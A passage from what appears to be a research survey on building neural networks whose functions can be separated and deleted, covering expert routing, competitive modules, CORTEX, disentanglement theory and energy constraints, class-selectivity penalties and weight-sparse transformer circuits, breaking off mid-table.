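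Suppose a router sends each token at random to one of two experts. Each expert is then trained on half of the virology text and half of the legal text, and learns both subjects. The experts have separate weights and process equal numbers of tokens, but deleting either one harms both subjects. A learned router doesn't assign tokens at random, but it is trained only to improve predictions, and the division that improves them most may not match subjects that people recognise.

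Without intervention, a router may also send nearly everything to a few experts, so designers often add a loss that encourages equal use. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this loss also makes experts specialise. They trained models with eight experts on mixtures of five to eight text classification tasks, and the router chose four experts for each token. They measured specialisation by purity, the share of an expert's gradients, by size, that comes from the task contributing most. They counted an expert as used if it received at least half of an equal share of the work.

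| How the router was trained | Accuracy | Experts used | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9% | 52% | 0.44 |
| With a load-balancing loss | 75.6% | 73% | 0.44 |
| With the balancing loss from Switch Transformers | 75.7% | 75% | 0.44 |
| With a loss that groups similar gradients | 77.0% | 62% | 0.56 |

The balancing losses spread the work but left purity where it was. The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, which rewards the router for

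Σ |Gₖ|² / dₖ,

where Gₖ is the sum of the gradients from the examples sent to expert k and dₖ is the number of examples. Gradients that point the same way add up to a long vector, while conflicting ones cancel. Take three gradients of length 1, where the first two have a dot product of 0.9 and each has a dot product of 0.2 with the third. Putting the first two together and the third alone scores 3.8/2 + 1 = 2.9. Either of the other pairings scores 2.2.

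This is a better basis for specialisation than equal use, and it improved accuracy by about a point. But a purity of 0.56 means 44% of the gradients in an average expert still come from other tasks. Purity also describes what an expert learns from, so it can't replace a test of deleting the expert.

### Modules that compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) ran a deletion test in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. Their method divides a layer of an image classifier into blocks, measures how strongly each block responds to an image, and switches off all but the strongest. Only the remaining block learns from that image's classification error. The method assigns modules without a router or labels.

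An additional loss keeps the competition useful. The strengths of the responses are converted into probabilities q for each image, and training minimises

(average of H(q) over the images) − H(average of q),

where H is the entropy, which is highest when all blocks are equally likely. The first term encourages a clear winner for each image. The second encourages different images to have different winners, so that one block does not take over the whole layer.

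With four blocks, the network classified 57.8% of test images correctly, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Among the 100 classes, broadly similar ones, such as different breeds of dog, shared a block about three times as often as they would by chance. Knowing which block won gave 0.65 nats of information about the class, out of a possible 1.39. In an ordinary network divided into arbitrary blocks, knowing which block was strongest gave only 0.04 nats.

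The results were less impressive when Rossigneux and Haroun deleted blocks. They assigned each class to the block that won most often on that class's images, then deleted each block in turn. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Layer | Classes assigned to the deleted block | All other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With competition | Second hidden layer | 22.4 | 11.4 |
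| Ordinary | Second hidden layer | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| With competition | Third hidden layer | 27.3 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | Third hidden layer | 19.9 | 13.1 |

With competition, deleting a block in the second hidden layer lowered accuracy on its own classes by 11.0 points more than on the others, compared with 10.6 points without competition. Competition made the winning block far more informative about the class, but it made deletion hardly any more selective. It clearly helped in the third hidden layer, where the difference was 18.2 points instead of 6.8. Even there, deleting a block lowered accuracy on the other classes by 9.2 points, so the blocks were far from exclusive. Each class is assigned to the block that wins most often on its images, but some of those images may depend on another block.

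The competition has to happen during training. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same extra loss but with all the blocks active. Different classes still produced their strongest responses in different blocks, but the blocks did not work reliably alone, because each had learned with the others active.

### Modules inside an ordinary model

Separate experts may be unnecessary if training can sort a model's existing weights by domain. *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) divides the weights of a language model into groups, such as the weights of one attention head. It assigns each group to a common module and to a module for each domain, in adjustable shares that add up to 1. A group might belong 90% to the law module and 10% to the common module.

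The gradients determine the shares. If text from different domains pushes a group's weights in similar directions, the group moves towards the common module. If one domain pushes much harder than the others and in a different direction, the group moves towards that domain's module. For two domains, the scores are

common = cos(G₁, G₂), and domain 1 = |G₁| / (|G₁| + |G₂|) − cos(G₁, G₂),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two domains' gradients for the group. Gradients of (3, 0) and (0, 1) give the common module 0, domain 1 a score of 0.75 and domain 2 a score of 0.25. Gradients of (3, 0) and (2, 0) give the common module a score of 1 and both domains negative scores.

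The shares then control what the group learns. Its common share learns from all text, and its share in law learns only from legal text. CORTEX is therefore a form of gradient routing in which the masks are learned during training, though people still have to label the domains. Meng and colleagues tested it on a small model with six artificial tasks, such as copying and addition, and on two Qwen3 models with six kinds of text, including code, law and biomedicine. The table shows the average increase in loss, in nats, after they removed a domain's module.

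| Model | Assignment | Module's own domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | CORTEX | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| 160 million parameters | Random | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B | CORTEX | 0.156 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | CORTEX | 0.166 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random | 0.030 | 0.010 |

The modules are close to exclusive on these domains but far from complete. An increase of 0.156 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by only about 14%. Removing a module subtracts only its share of each weight, so a group that belongs 90% to law keeps a tenth of its original strength. The Qwen models had also learned about law and medicine before CORTEX sorted their weights. Much of that knowledge probably lies in groups that belong mainly to the common module, which stays in place whichever domain a developer removes.

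## Can limits on activity separate functions without labels?

Concept units, gradient routing and CORTEX depend on labels, which are expensive, and people can only label functions they have thought of. Instead of using labels, some researchers limit the units' activity, for example by forbidding negative activations or penalising large ones. They hope that the representation needing the least activity under these limits gives each factor of variation, such as an object's colour or position, its own unit.

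### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the data alone can never be enough. Let z be a list of two or more independent factors, each with a continuous distribution. There are then infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and yet

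∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every value of z.

Changing any one factor therefore changes every component of f(z). If a process generates images from z, another process could generate the same images from f(z) by first undoing f. A method that uses only the images has no basis for choosing z over f(z).

For factors with bell-shaped distributions, f can be a simple rotation. The proof extends this to other distributions by turning each factor into a bell-shaped one, rotating, and turning the results back. Suppose two factors are uniform between −1 and 1 and have the values 0.5 and 0:

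| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Original factors | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of the distribution below this value | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Point on a bell curve with the same share below it | 0.67 | 0 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Share of the bell curve below this point | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Back to the range from −1 to 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Every step keeps the two numbers independent, so the numbers in each final pair are again independent and uniform between −1 and 1. But raising the first factor from 0 to 0.5 moves both outputs from 0 to 0.37.

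The theorem concerns arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues accept that real images may have structure a method could exploit, but such a method needs a bias that matches this structure.

### The β-VAE

Researchers had hoped that a fairly general bias would be enough. The best-known example is the β-VAE, which Higgins and co-workers published in 2017. It is a form of variational autoencoder, or VAE, which compresses an image into a few units and rebuilds the image from them. For each unit, the encoder produces a mean and a variance, and the unit's value is a random draw from the bell curve they define. Training maximises

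E[log p(image | z)] − β KL(q(z | image) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction from the random draws z. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed distribution p, in which the units are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An ordinary VAE uses β = 1, and a β-VAE uses a larger β.

For a unit with mean m and variance v, the KL divergence is ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v). A unit that ignores the image can keep m = 0 and v = 1, which gives a divergence of zero. A unit that encodes a precise value, with m = 1 and v = 0.01, has a divergence of 2.3 nats. A large β therefore limits how much information the units can carry. Burgess and co-workers argued that a network with so little capacity would specialise in the factor that most improves reconstruction, and they proposed relaxing the limit gradually so that the network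 could learn one factor at a time.

Locatello and colleagues tested the β-VAE and five related methods, most of which penalise dependence between the units more directly. They trained each method on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each strength. This produced more than 12,000 models, which they scored with six measures of disentanglement.

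The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. A run with a poor setting but a lucky starting point often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good setting.

Labels would show which runs had succeeded, but these methods are meant to avoid them. Label-free quantities, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the settings on a labelled dataset. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials when the data and measure stayed the same and only the starting point changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed.

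Stronger penalties also made the random draws from the units less correlated but generally made the means more correlated, and researchers normally use the means as the representation. When the means of two units always move together but only by a tiny amount, noise can hide the dependence and make their random draws look independent. Only one method, which penalises correlation between the means themselves, consistently avoided the problem.

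Models with higher scores also did not reliably need fewer examples to learn a new task, although Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later version of the study, adds that the measures do not always agree. The experiment is strong evidence that these six methods are unreliable without labels, though it doesn't rule out that a better bias could work.

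### Why low energy can favour one factor per unit

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proposed a more specific bias. Neurons in the brain cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. The equivalent in an artificial network is to require non-negative activations and penalise activity energy, the average squared activation summed over the units.

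Take two independent factors, x and y, each uniform between −1 and 1. Each has a variance of 1/3. An aligned pair of units carries x and y, and a rotated pair carries (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. If negative activations were allowed, both pairs would have an energy of 2/3. To keep the activations non-negative, the network has to add a constant to each unit:

| Pair | Lowest value | Constant needed | Energy per unit | Total energy |
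|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | −1 | 1 | 1/3 + 1² = 4/3 | 8/3 |
| Rotated | −√2 | √2 | 1/3 + (√2)² = 7/3 | 14/3 |

The rotated pair uses 75% more energy. Its first unit reaches its lowest value when x and y are both at their lowest, which can happen because the factors are independent. The unit therefore needs a constant large enough for that combination, and adding this constant on every input raises the energy. For a rotation by an angle θ, the total energy is 8/3 + 2|sin 2θ|, so even a small rotation away from the aligned pair increases it.

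Whittington and colleagues prove this for any number of independent factors with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −r to r. If each unit j computes a weighted sum of the factors, with weight Mⱼₖ on factor k, plus the smallest constant that keeps it non-negative, the energy is

(1 + r²/σ²)C + r² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|,

where C is the total variance of the units. If C is fixed, only the second term can change. It is zero exactly when no unit has a non-zero weight on more than one factor.

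A layer that is always off has no energy, so something must keep C from falling. A second theorem requires the layer to allow an exact reconstruction of the data, using output weights of a fixed total size. Without a limit on these weights, the network could shrink the activations and enlarge the weights to compensate, so the method needs a penalty on weights as well as on activity.

The second theorem avoids the impossibility result by making strong assumptions about the data. The data must be a linear mixture of the factors, and the mixture must keep the factors at right angles to one another. The curved function f in the earlier example would break this linear relationship, so the assumptions rule out f(z) as an alternative to z.

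The theorem also requires the representation to be linear. Whittington and colleagues added this assumption after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in their proof, and they now give a counterexample to the original version. Its four units hold the positive and negative parts of the rotated factors, such as max((x + y)/√2, 0) and max(−(x + y)/√2, 0). The next layer recovers each rotated factor by subtracting one part from the other. No unit needs a constant, so the total energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with output weights of the same size.

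Limiting energy favors neither aligned nor rotated codes of this kind. Four units that hold the positive and negative parts of x and y themselves also have an energy of 2/3, with output weights of the same size. This weakens the argument for ordinary networks, whose units usually turn negative sums into zero and can easily form such codes. Whittington and colleagues say their evidence for nonlinear representations is only experimental.

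Those experiments are fairly encouraging. They measured separation by the share of each unit's information that concerns the factor it carries most information about, rescaled so that 1 means every unit carries only one factor. In small linear networks trained on mixtures of six factors, the units separated the factors only when non-negativity, the activity penalty and the weight penalty were all present. A penalty that made activity sparse did not separate them. In nonlinear networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the data was a linear mixture of them, but only the later layers did when the data was nonlinear.

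They also trained VAEs on Shapes3D, computer-generated images that vary in six factors. They compared the models using the mutual information gap, which measures the difference between how much information the best and second-best units carry about each factor. Their version, with non-negative means and a penalty on weights, generally scored higher than the β-VAE. Adding non-negativity to the β-VAE improved its scores too. But calculating this score requires labels, so it can't be used to choose penalty strengths without them.

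Low energy also allows several units to share a factor. Four copies of a unit, each with half the activity, have the same energy as the original, because 4 × (½)² = 1. The constraints push each unit towards carrying only one factor, but they don't limit how many units carry the same one. To delete a factor, researchers would have to find every unit that carries it.

### When factors should share units

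The calculation assumed independent factors, but lamps and nightstands tend to appear together. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that whether factors separate depends less on their correlation than on whether their extreme values can occur together.

Suppose x and y still range from −1 to 1, but |x| + |y| never exceeds 1.2, so the data fills a square with its corners cut off. The lowest value of (x + y)/√2 is now −0.85 instead of −1.41. The constants add 0.85² + 0.85² = 1.44 to the energy of the rotated pair and 1² + 1² = 2 to that of the aligned pair. The rest of the energy is the same for both, so the rotated pair now uses less. The two pairs would use equal energy if the limit on |x| + |y| were √2, about 1.41.

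Dorrell and colleagues give an exact condition for a linear autoencoder with more units than factors, non-negative activations and exact reconstruction. Measure each factor sⱼ from its mean, and reverse its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The lowest-energy code gives every unit at most one factor if and only if

(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

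for every set of weights w that mixes factors, where ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is the covariance of two factors and each minimum is over the dataset. The left side represents a unit that mixes the factors, and the right side represents separate units. If mixing is cheaper for even one set of weights, the best code contains mixed units. With two uncorrelated factors between −1 and 1, the condition means that the smallest convex shape around the data must contain a circle of radius 1.

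Factors can be strongly correlated and still meet this condition. In the earlier whitening example, lamps and nightstands each appeared in half of the images but alone in only 10%. Under the energy constraint, separate units with values of 0 and 2 have a total energy of 4, while the pair rotated by 45 degrees has an energy of 6. The separate units have lower energy because all four combinations of lamp and nightstand, present or absent, occur.

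If every nightstand has a lamp beside it, the 10% of images that had only a nightstand now contain both objects. The condition fails because no image has a nightstand without a lamp. A unit for "lamp minus nightstand" can then never be negative and is zero in 90% of images, so it uses very little energy. A person would still want separate units for lamps and nightstands. The constraint produces a low-energy division of the data, which need not match the concepts people use.

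The condition predicted well which of many artificial datasets would produce mixed units in linear autoencoders, while a standard measure of dependence between the factors did not. In one pair of datasets, removing a single point turned a separated code into a mixed one. The code is this sensitive partly because the autoencoder must reconstruct every point exactly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed reconstruction errors, the autoencoder ignored very rare points.

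They also tested the idea in networks that the theorem does not cover. One network saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region, each as a number from one to nine. The hidden units separated the two answers when the constraints were applied and the positions were independent, but not without the constraints. Removing extreme combinations of positions from the training data made the units mix the answers, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlating the positions while keeping every combination caused less mixing than removing the extreme ones. The results were similar for a nonlinear autoencoder and for a method that learns from realistic images of objects. The corrected theorem does not settle whether the principle extends to nonlinear codes, so these results are the best reason to think it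 does.

The same principle predicts that a recurrent network that has to produce two waves will mix them in the same units if one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other. For example, whenever cos(t) is at 1 or −1, cos(2t) is at 1, so two of the four combinations of their extreme values never occur. Dorrell and colleagues found mixed units for such frequencies and separate units when the ratio of the frequencies was irrational.

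Recordings from animals' brains offer another test. In one experiment, rewards stayed in fixed places for the day, and neurons that normally represent only the animal's position began to respond to reward as well. In another, periods of fixed and random rewards alternated, and the neurons kept representing position alone. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, but only the second allowed every combination of the two. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the difference in a linear recurrent network. Its units represented reward and position separately as long as some of the simulated rooms had random rewards, and mixed them when none did.

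Overlooking a relevant factor can also distort measurements of exclusivity. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented only one of them. If a researcher knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third would appear to represent both known objects, because its position is correlated with theirs. Researchers can avoid this error by measuring what information a unit carries about each factor once the others are known, but only if they include all the relevant factors.

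All these networks are small, and researchers chose most of their factors in advance. The theory also assumes more units than factors, so it avoids the shortage of units that causes superposition. It is therefore unclear whether the same penalties would separate the many thousands of features in a large language model.

### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

Under energy limits, training determines what each unit represents. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) intervened more bluntly, rewarding or penalising image classifiers for having units that respond to a single class, such as one kind of animal. This method uses the class labels that the classifier already needs, but no additional labels for concepts.

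Their selectivity index for a unit is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A very small number in the denominator prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes, and 1 if it responds to only one. Training minimises

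classification loss − α × (average index),

with the average taken over the units in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it.

Without this term, ResNet18 had an average selectivity index of 0.35 and classified 51.6% of test images correctly on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. With α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Accuracy declined when the index fell below about 0.10. In a smaller network trained on an easier dataset, a 20-fold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

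Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and with α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the reward had left units dead or almost always silent, and concluded that neither explained the loss.

A penalised network might keep its class-selective features but rotate them away from individual units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums of units. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, so rotation cannot explain the whole drop in unit selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, however, their selectivity hardly changed, so the penalised networks evidently still had selective sums there even though their individual units had become less selective.

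Deleting units from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units, because several units may detect the same class. According to Leavitt and Morcos, studies that deleted single units generally found that selectivity did not help accuracy, but a study that deleted groups of units found signs that it did. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) discusses this evidence and accepts Leavitt and Morcos's conclusion, adding that common training techniques such as dropout also reduce selectivity without reducing performance.

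In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested the same kind of networks on damaged images. Penalising selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy across 15 kinds of damage from 13.5% to 17%. But it made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake. Rewarding selectivity made the networks more resistant to these attacks.

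Later work on a larger network complicates the claim that selectivity is unnecessary. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) applied the same penalty to ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet dataset. In the network's early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply over the first few passes through the data and then fell. Penalising selectivity from the start made the network significantly less accurate, but starting the penalty after five passes made little difference.

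Leavitt and Morcos were among the co-authors, so this is not an independent replication. The result suggests that selective units help the network learn early in training and matter less later, although a strong penalty could also disrupt early training in other ways. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high throughout training, and deleting selective units did more damage than deleting random ones. Ranadive and colleagues expected this, since these layers supply the class information the network uses to make its decision.

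The experiments are good evidence against forcing every unit in an image classifier to prefer one class, but much weaker evidence against separating functions in general, because a class is often the wrong thing for a unit to represent. A unit that detects fur is useful for recognizing many animals. If it responded equally to half of the 200 classes and not at all to the rest, its index would be only 0.34, even if it carried only information about fur. Rewarding selectivity would push such a unit to respond to one class and stop detecting fur in the others.

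Leavitt and Morcos also applied the reward to nearly the whole network, so the drop in accuracy it caused is weak evidence about methods such as gradient routing and GRAM, which reserve only a small part of the network for each function.

A high index does not guarantee completeness, because many units can respond strongly to cats. It does not guarantee exclusivity either. A unit that averages 1 on cats, 0.02 on dogs and 0.01 on horses has an index close to 1, but a later layer may still be able to use the small difference between the unit's responses to dogs and horses.

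## Do networks with few connections have separable circuits?

Researchers can limit how many connections each unit has, instead of limiting its activity. A unit with few inputs and outputs can take part in only a few computations, so it has fewer ways to acquire several functions during training.

The three layers from the two-concept example show why this might help. Suppose one earlier unit supplies a, another supplies b, and one later unit needs each of them. The layers then need different numbers of connections:

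| Layer | Connections in | Connections out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Redundant | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rotated | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The ordinary loss is the same for all three, but a limit on connections favours the aligned layer. The limit also discourages spare copies, since each copy needs at least one more connection.

But limiting connections can also encourage sharing. If two outputs both need a + b, computing the sum once in a shared unit takes four connections, while computing it separately for each output takes six. Removing connections also doesn't relieve a shortage of units.

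### Penalising long connections

An early method, brain-inspired modular training, makes some connections more expensive than others. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, start from the observation that reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights. Brains are different, because a long nerve fibre takes up energy and space and delays the signal. The method therefore gives every unit a position in a plane and minimises

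prediction loss + λ Σ d|w|, with d = A|p − p′| + y.

Here w is the weight between two units in neighbouring layers, p and p′ are the units' positions along their layers (from 0 to 1), A is the width of the layers and y is the gap between them. A similar term penalises the units' constants. With A = 0, every connection has the same length and the penalty only encourages small weights.

In one experiment, A was 2 and y was 0.1. A weight of 0.5 between units directly opposite each other adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the sum. The same weight between units at opposite ends of their layers adds 2.1 × 0.5 = 1.05, or 21 times as much.

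Gradient steps can leave a useful long connection in place, because moving its function to a nearer unit would take many small changes that make predictions worse at first. So every 200 steps, the method takes the units with the largest total weights and swaps each one with whichever unit in its layer shortens the connections most. Each unit's weights move with it, so the network's output stays the same.

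Liu and colleagues trained a network on four inputs to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. The network split into two parallel modules, one for each formula, and each module used only the two inputs it needed. The loss was 0.0074, compared with 0.0058 under ordinary training. On two other sets of formulas, the loss was roughly 8 and 11 times as high as under ordinary training, though still small.

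One of those sets shows how the penalty encourages sharing units between outputs. The network had to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². It used one unit for each square, so deleting the unit for x₁² would damage all three outputs.

Separate groups of connections can also share a function. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 developed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The modules evidently work together on every answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but removing one voter usually wouldn't change the result of a majority vote.

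*Growing Brains* (2023) later extended the idea to recurrent networks trained on 20 simple cognitive tasks. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks whose penalty depended on distance became steadily more modular as the penalty grew, while modularity in networks whose penalty ignored distance peaked at a weaker penalty. This measure of modularity describes connections, so it has the same limitation as the picture of three modules.

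### Training with most weights at zero

A penalty on weights leaves many small ones that still carry some information. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead set most weights to exactly zero. They trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code, using a design similar to GPT-2's. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

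After each training step, the method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its weights, which are currently 0.90, −0.02 and 0. If the next step changes them to 0.89, −0.01 and 0.03, the third weight replaces the second. Weights set to zero can return because training still calculates their gradients. All the weights may be nonzero at first, and the number allowed falls gradually over the first half of training.

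OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes models in which each unit has a few dozen connections instead of thousands. These models can have many more units than an ordinary model with the same number of non-zero weights, which eases the shortage of units. Gao and colleagues also limit activity mildly, allowing about a quarter of the activations at each restricted point to be non-zero.

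### Measuring the size of a circuit

To test whether functions had separated, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. A circuit consists of nodes and the non-zero weights between them, called edges. A node can be an MLP unit, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the hidden state. For example, an MLP unit that reads one entry and writes to one entry forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

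Their search gives each node a mask that is either on or off. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. Training adjusts the masks to lower the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on. Because an on-off switch has no useful gradient, the search uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss reaches a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

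At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training data. The main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. If ten entries of the hidden state feed ten units in a dense model, all 100 weights count as edges, but a sparse model with the same nodes would lack most of them.

A replication that counted nodes suggests this isn't the whole explanation. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained models on children's stories and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two tasks. On a third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the reduction was smaller.

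Gao and colleagues tested each circuit in two ways. To test whether it was sufficient, they replaced the activation of every node outside it with that node's average, and the model could still do the task. To test whether it was necessary, they did the same to only the nodes in the circuit, and performance collapsed. The second test is evidence that the circuit is complete in the model as trained, but retraining might still restore the function from information elsewhere in the model.

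### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, a string has to close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two stages.

The first MLP uses two units to process the opening mark. One, a quote detector, writes a positive value to entry 985 of the hidden state for either kind of mark. The other identifies the type, writing a positive value to entry 460 for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.

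The second stage is an attention head in layer 10. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and copies values mainly from the tokens that match best. In this head, the key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the type unit, and the query is always positive at the last token. The head therefore attends mainly to the opening mark and copies its type.

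Suppose the type unit gives 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for any other token. If the head places 90% of its attention on the opening mark, it copies 0.9 or −0.9 to the last token. The sign then determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues used this to predict that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did, which is better evidence for their explanation than a sensible-looking diagram. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

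### What pruning can get wrong

Drori's results also give reason to be cautious about circuits found by pruning. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she". Pruning had evidently assembled a new function from parts of the model that served other purposes.

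Nodes also changed roles after pruning. One identified the gender of the first name in the pruned model but not in the original. In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun matching the first of two names, and the examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both names had the same gender, evidently because they chose the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model was right 81% of the time on those sentences, so it must have chosen the pronoun in some other way.

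Drori mostly set inactive nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages and may have made the circuits less faithful, so the failures don't directly refute OpenAI's circuits. They do show that small size and good performance are not enough to identify the part of a model responsible for a function. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would replace the excluded nodes with values from other inputs, and that circuits are much less likely to pass it.

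### Capability and cost

With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Increasing the total while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because there are more places to put the same number of connections. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports this limit.

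The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Modern processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are too scattered to form such blocks. Better software might narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team describes a simple way to ensure that interactions are sparse, but calls the amount of computation needed for training a "terrible cost".

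### Bridges to dense models

Researchers could partly avoid this problem by using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues train the sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which converts them back.

One loss measures the difference between the converted activations and the real ones. Two others measure how closely the final predictions match the dense model's when the calculation switches models partway through. For these, training runs an input through part of the dense model, converts its activations and finishes the calculation in the sparse model, or does the reverse.

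The researchers then changed the entry for quotation type in a sparse model with four layers and used a bridge to convert this into a change in the dense model. After an opening double quote, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These interventions show that a sparse model can help locate a useful direction in a dense model. However, the dense model still has no separate unit for the function, and the researchers didn't test what else that direction represents.

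In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues decompose a trained model's weights instead of training a sparse model. They approximate a weight matrix W as AB, where most entries of A and B are zero, so each intermediate unit connects to only a few inputs and outputs. They tested this on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. When the replacements were similarly accurate, their circuits usually needed fewer connections than those from other methods, and the procedure used less than 1% as much data. But the decomposition only describes the dense model more conveniently, and the model's own units remain as entangled as before.

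### Can a person understand a single weight?

A circuit explains how a weight works on a chosen task, but the weight may do something different elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether one short rule could describe when a weight matters across ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules. For one weight, a successful rule was that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

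They check a rule by removing the weight and restoring it only at the tokens where the rule applies. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns. In the inverse check, they restore the weight everywhere else, which should make little difference.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.3409, the inverse score is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse score is at most 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half of the tokens, because a rule that applied to every token would pass both checks without explaining anything.

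The study compared two sparse models with two dense ones. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights whose rules passed. The last column counts only those whose rules passed reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
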